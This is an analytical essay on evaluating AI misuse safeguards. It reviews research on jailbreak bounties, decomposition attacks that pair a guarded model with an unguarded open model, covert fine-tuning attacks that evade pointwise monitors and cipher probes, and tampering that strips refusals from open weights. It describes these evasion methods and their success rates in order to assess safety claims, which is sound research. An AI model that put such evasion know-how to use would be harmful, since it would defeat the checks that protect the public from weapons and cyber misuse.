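Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, which was meant for everyday use. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that most people who try to jailbreak the system for a few hours will fail.

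The result is weaker evidence that the last system is better than the others. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparisons also involved different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed partway through. The saving in computing power is much clearer, since the last system needs only 3.5% as much as the first.

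According to a footnote about the two-stage system, nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a claim that attackers couldn't find a universal jailbreak would have been true of the bounty hunters but not of the experts. Anthropic has tried to recruit more skilled testers, and in May 2025 it limited one classifier bounty to people it had invited. Even so, the total hours spent by hundreds of people don't show what a few specialists could do in the same time.

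Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 for jailbreaks before its June 2026 release. According to SC Media, participants in a public bounty found no universal jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, but they found two that worked on specific tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker pursued offensive cyber tasks for up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

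The 5.4% success rate in the automated test does not contradict the bounty's finding of no universal jailbreaks. The bounty counts methods that people found, while the test counts tasks that a program completed.

The US government's restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates to June 12, started an argument over what kind of jailbreak matters. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also said a separate jailbreak claimed by a hacker was not a real one.

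In July Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time but would rate zero today, since every scanner can detect the flaw.

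This is a sensible way to compare jailbreaks, and it would have given Anthropic and the government common terms for their argument. But a low rating for one jailbreak is weak evidence of what an attacker could get by combining several, so the draft lets reviewers raise a rating when jailbreaks are more dangerous together.

### How long experts need

AISI tests many companies' models, so its figures are a useful check on developers' own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave answers nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. However, the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen. Of two models released six months apart, the first took ten minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and the second more than seven hours.

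Those numbers support a claim that safeguards improved by a factor of about 40 for one type of harm, against experts, on one pair of models, but not a claim about the industry. Davies reports that among recent models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. More capable models are not reliably safer either. In a competition AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

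The ten-minute attack was already public and the seven-hour one was new, so "expert hours" sometimes measures the time needed to discover a jailbreak and sometimes the time needed to use one. Once somebody publishes the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker may also need only minutes, unless the provider fixes the vulnerability first. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. That is plausible, but it doesn't protect the model if the novice can copy an existing attack.

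Fixes are harder to evaluate than the original safeguards. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request it tested, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before the update, and AISI had published no figure for the updated version.

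Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software searches for the jailbreaks, an attacker's resources are better measured in queries, accounts and money. Account bans then matter more, because a program that needs thousands of suspicious queries will go through many accounts.

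### Attackers who also have an open model

So far this section has assumed that the attacker has only the hosted model. In practice, anyone can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. That model is less capable than the hosted one, but it will help with dangerous work that the hosted one refuses.

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation. The attacker breaks a dangerous task into questions that look harmless, asks the guarded model, and uses the unguarded model to put the answers together. They call the benefit *misuse uplift*:

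> Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here *T* is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes using both models together, and r_weak is the share the unguarded model completes alone. Subtracting r_weak matters because an attacker gains nothing from the guarded model on tasks the unguarded model can already complete.

Most existing tests can't measure this difference because their questions are either easy enough for weak models or so harmless that guarded models answer them. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and filtered them in three steps. They kept the questions on which several strong, compliant models agreed, then narrowed these to the ones a safety-trained Claude model refused, and finally to the ones weak models usually got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

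The table gives results for five of the seven guarded models on the biology questions. The attacker could query the guarded model up to twelve times per question and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the unguarded partner.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Harmless-looking parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
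| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting up the questions made the largest difference for GPT-5, which had the best defenses against ordinary jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the partial ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions directly, splitting them up was less effective than a normal jailbreak. An evaluator who looked only at the first two columns would greatly overestimate how strong GPT-5's safeguards are against an attacker with both models.

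The benchmark has only 50 questions, so the margin of error on GPT-5's 50.6% is about 14 percentage points either way, though that is too small to explain the gap from 18.7%. The questions are multiple choice, so some correct answers are lucky guesses. The researchers also treated agreement among strong models as proof that an answer was correct. And making a weapon takes much more than answering a biology question. The results are evidence that refusals can hide how much help a model gives, but the exact amount is uncertain.

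The attacker's second model has also become much better. In July 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A better open model makes the pair more capable, but it doesn't necessarily increase misuse uplift, because the open model can also do more alone. Developers who report only uplift could therefore report a decrease while the total danger grows.

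### Training an open model on harmless answers

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needs the guarded model for every new task. Kaunismaa and colleagues studied an attacker who uses it only to get training data for other models. They fine-tuned open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, so the guarded model never had to answer a dangerous one. They then tested the open models on eight chemical weapons tasks.

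They measured the result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

> PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

In this formula, *m* is the test score, *W* is the original open model, *F* is the same model after fine-tuning, and *S* is a strong model without safeguards. If the original scored 1, the strong model 3 and the fine-tuned model 1.8, PGR would be 0.8 / 2, or 40%.

Llama 3.3 70B had a PGR of 38.8%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers produced little or no improvement, which suggests that the guarded model's answers were responsible for the gain. The researchers also controlled for length, because graders tend to give longer answers higher scores.

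The researchers then tried a version of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. At first the classifiers blocked 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, which would have made the service useless to chemists. The researchers still obtained 4,035 usable answers on everyday subjects that involve some chemistry. Training on these answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unguarded model, so the classifiers provided essentially no protection against this attack.

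Refusals did help in another comparison. Training the open model on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for a similar set of harmless answers. Keeping the harmful answers from the attacker therefore reduced the gain by about a third. Answers on subjects further from the target produced gains of 17% or less. A provider could in principle restrict only the most relevant subjects, but it would have to refuse many legitimate customers or check who they are.

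Training on answers from more capable guarded models worked better. Answers from Claude 4 Opus raised Llama's PGR to 71.1%. That figure still uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, so it doesn't mean that Llama came close to Claude 4 Opus. The increase shows that releasing a new closed model can make an existing open model more dangerous, even if the new model's refusals work perfectly.

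Anthropic treats requests aimed at training other models as a risk, and Axios reports that Fable 5 also passes some of these requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This keeps the best answers out of an attacker's training data if the system recognizes the attempt. But attempts are hard to recognize when each question looks like ordinary chemistry, and the results with Claude 4 Opus suggest that a less capable model's answers can still be useful for training.

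### Judging users and tasks instead of requests

Some safety claims count how many dangerous requests get an answer. That number can be close to zero even when an attacker completes many dangerous tasks, because it leaves out questions that are useful for those tasks but harmless by themselves. Improving the classifier may not help if it sees only one question at a time.

Brown and colleagues measured how hard such questions are to detect. They used AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard classifier, Llama Guard, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

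A monitor that looked at each user's history worked better. It kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, which a language model then judged together. With a large model, the score on split-up tasks rose from 0.71 when judging prompts separately to 0.86 when judging users. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. When harmful prompts made up a small part of a user's activity, all the monitors produced many more false alarms.

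False alarms matter because attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor catches 60% of attackers but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 167 innocent users for every attacker it caught. With rates like these, which are invented for illustration, a provider could use the monitor to choose accounts for human review but could not reasonably ban everyone it flags. The monitor also has to link all of an attacker's queries to one person, so it works less well if new accounts are easy to open.

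Monitoring users helps less against an attacker who is collecting training data. By the time the provider closes the account, the attacker may already have enough answers to train an open model and no longer need the hosted one. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest identity checks and restricting some scientific abilities to vetted customers. They also suggest that developers of open models test, before release, how much their models could gain from this kind of training.

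A developer that wants its claim to cover these attackers should test complete tasks and give the testers a current open model that doesn't refuse requests. The claim might be that novices with that model, and with 1,000 queries and three accounts on the developer's service, complete fewer than 5% of a stated set of tasks. A separate test would have to cover what the open model learns from the hosted model's answers. The developer would need to repeat both tests when a better open model appears, even if its own service hasn't changed.

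## Claims about customers who can fine-tune a hosted model

A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its refusals, sometimes without meaning to. So a developer can't assume that refusal results for the original model hold for the versions its customers train. It can still make claims about its safeguards, because it runs those versions on its own machines and can filter, inspect or withdraw them. The published evidence supports only narrow claims of this kind, mostly about attacks that researchers have already built.

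### From upload to use

A malicious customer goes through the same steps as a legitimate one to fine-tune a hosted model. For example, a pharmacy chain that wants an assistant to answer customers in its own style uploads 5,000 past questions and answers to a fine-tuning service. The provider trains a customized version of the model on them, and the chain then sends requests to that version through the API.

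| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Data upload | The training examples | Every example, and which account sent it |
| Screening | Whether to revise a rejected dataset and try again | Which examples its classifier flags |
| Training | Some settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights | The training run and the new weights |
| Evaluation | Nothing | The customized model's answers to any test questions |
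| Hosting | The prompts | Every request and reply, and the model's internal activations |
| Monitoring of use | How many requests and accounts to use | Each account's history, alongside its training data |

OpenAI's service rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate the company's usage policies, according to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025). This lets a few violations through, and some tolerance is hard to avoid because the pharmacy's honest data will mention overdoses and controlled drugs. Companies have also differed in how much they screen. For *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere tried the fine-tuning services for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models screened training data, but Google did not block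 harmful data before training.

The provider usually chooses the training method. A common choice is *low-rank* fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The provider can also mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports experiments in which defenses designed for one phase (before, during or after training) rarely worked against attacks from another, which is a reason not to depend on any one of these steps. How well a defense worked also varied with the model, so a provider would need to test its defenses on every model it offers for fine-tuning.

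Before hosting a fine-tuned model, the provider can test it on a standard set of harmful questions. This test catches a model that now answers everything, but it can miss one that misbehaves only when a request takes a particular form. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack after which the model still refused a harmful question in plain English but answered the same question when it was written in a cipher.

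Once the model is in use, the provider can apply all the filters, monitoring and bans available for an ordinary hosted model. It also knows what the customer trained the model to do, so it can notice if, for example, a pharmacy's assistant starts receiving long strings of scrambled text. A ban sets back an attacker more than it would at prompt access, because the attacker loses the customized model along with the account and has to get another dataset through screening to replace it.

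### Customized models need their own results

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the customer's examples, but not for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, warns in a policy brief that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets weakens a model's safety to some extent. The fine-tuning survey also found that purely harmless examples can do this. It adds that training can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often.

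Deliberate attempts go much further. Murphy and colleagues scored models on how specific and convincing their answers to harmful questions were. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost every question and scored 6% at most. Afterwards, all three scored over 80%. The scoring method is imperfect, since one version of a DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though the quality of its answers had fallen significantly. Murphy and colleagues also thought a simple filter on the replies would have stopped the attacks they used. Their results are strong evidence against relying on refusals after fine-tuning, but they provide much less evidence about a service that filters replies well.

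Accidental weakening affects people who never fine-tune anything. The pharmacy's customers have only prompt access, but they use the customized model, so a jailbreak result for the original model doesn't apply to them.

The formula for a safety claim can take this into account. Write *M* for the original model and *M_D* for the model that results from training it on dataset *D*. The claim becomes:

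> For every dataset D that the provider accepts, H(M_D) < T

Here H is the worst result the customer can get from *M_D* within their budget, with the provider's filters and monitoring running. To establish H, the provider needs a red team that chooses its own datasets. It can't establish it by testing the customized models it already hosts, because most customers are honest and their datasets are far from the worst case. The claim should state how many training jobs the red team could run, how large the datasets could be, which settings the team could change, and whether the service explained its rejections.

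A provider can make its safety claim easier to support by choosing which models customers may train. At the time of the FAR.AI tests, the strongest Anthropic model available for fine-tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. If a claim about a model's limited capabilities holds even after hostile training, a failure of screening matters much less.

### Why checking examples one at a time is not enough

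Most screening and filtering methods judge one item at a time, either a training example or a request with its reply. Davies and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, call this *pointwise* detection. They argue that a provider using only pointwise checks can't stop a capable attacker, however good the checks are.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text. For example, a forum moderator might ask a model to classify a threatening message, and OpenAI's published rules for its models allowed such requests. The second is that the model's replies to these requests vary naturally. It might express the same judgment in several wordings.

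Under the first assumption, a customer can place a dangerous question in a request without breaking any rules. Under the second, the model has several acceptable replies, and training can make its choice among them depend on the answer to the dangerous question. The original model could then plausibly have produced every training example and every later reply for an honest customer. A detector that judges them separately will miss the harmful information, which is in the pattern across examples, and a provider that blocked them anyway would also block the moderator.

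Davies and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about making explosives and violating copyright. They added two monitors of their own, based on the small OpenAI model o1-mini, one to detect violations of OpenAI's rules and the other to detect anything suspicious. On 61 explosives questions that were not in the training data, GPT-4o answered 98.4% correctly under each of two versions of the attack without the monitors. With both monitors running, it scored 96.7% under one version and 82.0% under the other. The monitors worked better against two older attacks, which used codes, reducing their scores from 62.3% to 16.4% and from 90.2% to 34.4%.

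A better monitor would help against the older attacks, since the researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, could decode the encoded messages. But if the two assumptions hold, even a perfect monitor that checks one item at a time would find nothing to flag in the new attack.

The experiment tested whether safeguards block access to what the model already knows. The researchers kept only questions on which several leading models agreed, so GPT-4o probably knew most of the answers before fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that customers could teach the model new dangerous skills in the same covert way.

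### Ways around the argument

A provider could try to make the first assumption false by rejecting any request that contains harmful text, whatever the customer wants done with it. Screening only the training data this way would not be enough. When Davies and colleagues removed all harmful text from the training data, the two versions still answered 96.7% and 78.7% of the explosives questions correctly with both monitors running. But the questions had to appear in later requests, so a strict input filter would have stopped the attacks they tested.

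Such a filter would hinder moderators, and AI agents that come across harmful text while reading web pages. A provider may accept this for a narrow subject such as biological weapons. But strict filters can also block many harmless requests. In the experiment described in the previous section, Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers blocked nearly all the harmless chemistry questions.

The second assumption is harder to remove. The provider could have another model reword every reply, which would destroy any information carried by the wording. Rewording wouldn't destroy information carried by the substance, such as which of several correct answers the model picks.

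The paper leaves open whether a provider could detect the attack by examining many examples together. Certain replies go with certain answers, so there is a pattern to find, but the detector would have to work out which feature of the replies matters and perhaps also know the answers to the dangerous questions. The researchers made detection harder by training GPT-4o-mini to use up to nine different replies for each answer, which it learned with little loss of accuracy. They did not build a detector for groups of examples and try to evade it, so the experiment is only weak evidence that one would fail.

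Davies and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions, though they sketched a method for longer answers. A reply chosen from four possibilities can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. English text contains very roughly one bit per character after ideal compression, so 2,000 characters of instructions would take around 1,000 replies. This estimate is rough, and an attacker who used more than four possible replies would need fewer of them, but it suggests that limiting requests and monitoring whole accounts could matter a lot here. Davies and colleagues did not think their attack was the most practical one available.

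Even if a provider's classifier catches 99% of harmful training examples, that doesn't support the claim that customers cannot train the model to help with weapons.

### Monitoring the model's internal activations

A provider runs the customized model, so it can read the model's activations as well as its text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, from August 2025, tests a monitor that uses these activations. Its threat model is a customer who can upload any set of prompts and answers, adjust the training settings, and then use the resulting model through the provider. The paper focuses on *cipher attacks*, in which the customer trains the model to use a code that makes harmful exchanges look like nonsense or innocent prose.

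The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, for ordinary purposes such as general chat and questions about proteins, and others to carry out seven cipher attacks. Their monitor is a linear probe that calculates the probability that a request is harmful from one layer's activations after the model has processed the last token of the input. The provider picks the thresholds and could, for example, block requests above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 for review.

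They trained one probe on activations from many fine-tuned models so that it would also work on new ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests each monitor caught for the three codes left out of the probe's training. The first two codes resemble ones in the training data, but the paper classifies the third as a new family.

| Monitor | Letter substitution | Message hidden in verse | New family |
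|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| A Claude model told to look for codes | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The customized model judging requests itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

An ordinary moderation filter is almost useless against coded requests. The probe is much better, although the paper's headline figure of over 99% detection is slightly generous, since the probe's rate on one code was 96.8%. Both language models did better than the probe on that code and worse on the hidden messages, so a provider might benefit from combining them with the probe. Relying on the customized model to judge itself is risky, because the attacker trained that model and could have trained it to give the wrong verdict.

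The test on a new family is also less demanding than it sounds, because its code replaces characters with other symbols, as several codes in the probe's training data did. The researchers tried two ciphers that were more secure but left them out because the model couldn't learn to give harmful answers in them. They expect future models to manage more sophisticated ciphers.

False alarms seem manageable on this benchmark. The probe classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly on the copies fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, and the paper describes the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate.

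Even the probe's worst result, 96.8%, could be useful when combined with account bans, because replacing a customized model takes a lot of work. But an attacker who found a type of request that the probe misses could keep making such requests.

It is therefore an important gap that the researchers did not test *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker knows about the probe and trains the model to evade it. They did find that after removing the direction in the activations that the first probe relied on, they could fit another probe that worked about as well, and they could repeat this about 100 times. They conclude that any one probe may miss harm that shows up along other directions. But the same finding might help the defender, since an attacker would have to hide from many possible probes without knowing which ones the provider uses.

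They also didn't test the probe on the attack that Davies and colleagues designed. The probe judges one request at a time, but the argument against pointwise detection doesn't settle whether the probe would work, because that argument is about text that looks innocent. Davies and colleagues suspect that their training changes only how the model reports its answer, not how it works the answer out. If so, the activations may contain traces of the harmful answer. But the probe would also have to avoid flagging the forum moderator, whose requests contain similar harmful text for a good reason. Nobody has published a result for either case, so a developer could use the August 2025 work to support a claim about known kinds of cipher, but not about fine-tuning customers in general.

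### OpenAI is closing its self-serve service

The number of providers these claims apply to is changing. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never run one. From July 2, it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

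The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI found the service too dangerous. The closure does limit who can attack this way. Someone who wants to train an OpenAI model through the self-serve platform now needs access to an organization that already uses it, and after January that won't work either.

However, customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled several older fine-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for retirement on October 23, 2026. Fine-tuned versions of newer models could stay in service well after training ends. Until all these fine-tuned models are retired, a safety claim about the platform has to cover models that customers trained under earlier screening rules.

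### What Tinker offers and what its terms say

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the US company Thinking Machines Lab, has become more widely available over the same period. It started with 14 models in October 2025, then dropped its waitlist and added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking that December, according to the company's announcement *Tinker*. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service had added more than 20 others by its first anniversary, including models from the Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families, all developed in China.

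Tinker's customers control more of the training than the pharmacy in the earlier example does. They write the training program on their own computers and decide what it rewards, then call four functions that generate text, calculate how the weights should change, make the change and save the result. Tinker supplies the hardware. The same text can change a model in different ways depending on what the customer's program rewards, so Tinker would learn less about the result from screening the data than a service that runs a fixed training method would.

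Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* make customers responsible for their data, forbid illegal or harmful uses, and let the company suspend anyone who breaks the rules. They also give it the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' activity by automated or manual review. The company therefore has a legal basis for acting against misuse, but the terms don't commit it to checking any dataset or finished model. A safeguard claim would need evidence of how the company uses these powers and how often that works.

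Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, sets more specific rules for the company's own models. It bans using them to help make weapons with mass-casualty potential, attack critical infrastructure or create malicious code. It also bans removing a model's built-in protections to produce prohibited material. The company could enforce that last ban on Tinker before the customer asks any harmful questions, but it could not do this with a copy on someone else's computer.

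Tinker's terms allow customers to download many of the models they have trained. Most of the models on Tinker are open-weight, so a customer can fine-tune one, take the new weights and never use the service again. A safety claim about such a model has to hold against attackers with weight access. The advantage Tinker gives these attackers is cheap use of hardware, which belongs under budget in the formula. Very few people could train a trillion-parameter model on their own machines.

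Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between prompt access and publishing the weights. It accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompting, but argues that the risk stays below that of open weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. This argument is sound for models that customers can't download. The company also suggests offering fine-tuning to vetted defenders first, which would reduce the number of possible attackers while the company learns how people use the model.

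Thinking Machines Lab put part of this into practice on November 5, 2026, when it offered its new model, Inkling 2 Small, for fine-tuning on Tinker but kept the weights closed. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers would be able to download their trained versions only once the company published the original weights. It planned to do that the following week, after outside safety tests, so customers could fine-tune the model before those tests were complete. This is easier to defend than publishing untested weights, since the company could still have withdrawn the model if the testers had found something alarming. But with only a week planned between the two stages, it had little time to learn from how customers used the model.

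Thinking Machines Lab also has a free research service that only lets customers prompt its models. The terms prohibit fine-tuning the models or obtaining the weights, and the company again reserves the right to monitor use without promising to do so. A result from that service would not be evidence about the same model on Tinker.

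## Claims about attackers who hold the weights

Once attackers have a copy of a model's weights, its developer can no longer claim that filters, monitoring or bans will stop them. The developer may still be able to claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that removing its protections would cost more than a stated amount. Tests with small budgets give some support to both claims, but a determined attacker can often afford to spend more than the testers did.

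### What possession changes

An attacker with the weights avoids the provider's filters and its checks on training data, and also gets unlimited attempts. They can fail repeatedly on their own computer without anyone noticing, and can learn from each failure.

The developer also has to commit to a defense before release, and the attacker can then study the released weights and decide how long to train (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026, *A Few Steps Further*). The developer can't fix this by training the defense for longer, because the attacker can train longer too.

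Release is also irreversible, so a claim about published weights has to hold for as long as anyone might want to use the model, including against attacks invented after its release. The claim tends to weaken over time because attack methods improve while the model stays the same.

Once one skilled person has removed a protection and uploaded the modified model, people who couldn't have removed it themselves can use it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The attacker budget in a safety claim should therefore be that of the best-resourced person who might share a modified model, which may be far larger than a typical misuser's.

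Once an attacker has downloaded or stolen the weights, claims that depend on the provider's controls no longer hold. Claims about how long it takes to find a jailbreak also fail, because the attacker may no longer need one. A claim that the model refuses harmful requests holds only if the refusals withstand changes to the weights. A capability claim that accounts for further training is the most likely to hold.

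### The safety gap

The *safety gap* is the difference between how useful a model is for harm with its safeguards and without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measure harmful usefulness as a product:

> E = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is E after removing the safeguards minus E before removing them.

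Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models comply with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% once someone has removed their safeguards. The smaller model gets 40% of the questions right and the larger one 80%. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives E, which rises from 0.02 to 0.38 for the smaller model and from 0.04 to 0.76 for the larger one. A developer that published only refusal rates would report the same result for both models, although the larger one has twice the safety gap.

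Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models complied far more often once the researchers removed their safeguards, and larger models knew more, so the gap between the versions with and without safeguards widened with size. As models become more capable, a good refusal score is therefore weaker evidence of what an attacker could get from the weights.

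The measure is crude. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge that answered every question would score about 0.25 by chance. The toolkit also removes safeguards in only two ways, and a better method might reveal a larger gap.

The formula shows two ways to limit what an attacker gains. A developer can try to keep compliance low even after someone alters the weights, which is the aim of *tamper resistance*, or it can keep accuracy low by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

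### Training refusals to withstand changes

Ordinary safety training lowers a loss, L_align, which is small when the model refuses harmful requests and remains useful for everything else. Many tamper-resistance methods add a term for what happens after an attack. In the notation of Zloczower and colleagues, with θ standing for the weights:

> L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ′ is the set of weights after a simulated attack, R is a penalty for how badly the attacked model behaves, and λ controls how much that penalty counts. One well-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), repeatedly simulates several steps of harmful training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

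Other methods try to make a successful attack useless. SEAM trains the model so that learning harmful answers moves its weights in the opposite direction from learning ordinary tasks. An attacker who teaches the model to be harmful therefore also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses, including these two. Some of the others train refusals to withstand small disturbances to the model, and a few scramble the internal activations that harmful answers depend on. The researchers argue that all fifteen protect only against a limited attacker, such as one who trains briefly or changes the weights slightly. With enough further training, the weights move outside the range that the defense covers.

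### How well the refusals held

Developers of these defenses often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the same kinds of defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to severely damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

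To test defenses in a standard way, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models in *TAMPERBENCH*. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. They tried 40 configurations of each attack and kept the one that made the model most harmful, as long as its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell by no more than 10%. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests.

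The limit on lost knowledge matters because a model that complies with every request may be too damaged to be useful. Without that limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, every model's worst result was above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 with no added defense and 0.76 with TAR. But the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that ignored the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that loss for so little protection.

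The researchers then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none resisted the full set of attacks. Two of the seven reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, but those models were still easy to make harmful. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

Some defenses worked against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, which penalizes the progress that a simulated step of harmful training would make, reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. After a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense in this comparison.

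The weaker attack resembles what a customer might get past a fine-tuning service that screens data and limits training. A defense that adds almost no protection to published weights could therefore still be useful in a hosted model that customers can fine-tune.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models against an attacker who keeps training. They continued the same harmful training for 3,375 steps at three settings. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale.

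A model counts as "more harmful than at release" after even a small rise, and the smallest was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the most aggressive setting, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one reached 0.528.

The one clear exception was a defense called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. However, before the attack, the defended model had 42.5% accuracy on a set of general tests, compared with 66.4% for the original. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end, but general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker got a much less useful model. Each run used a single random seed, and the researchers note that an even longer attack might have overcome VAA on Zephyr too.

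A model that resists further training can still be vulnerable to other attacks by someone who holds its weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two simple attacks that involve no further training. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one set, the stronger attack raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

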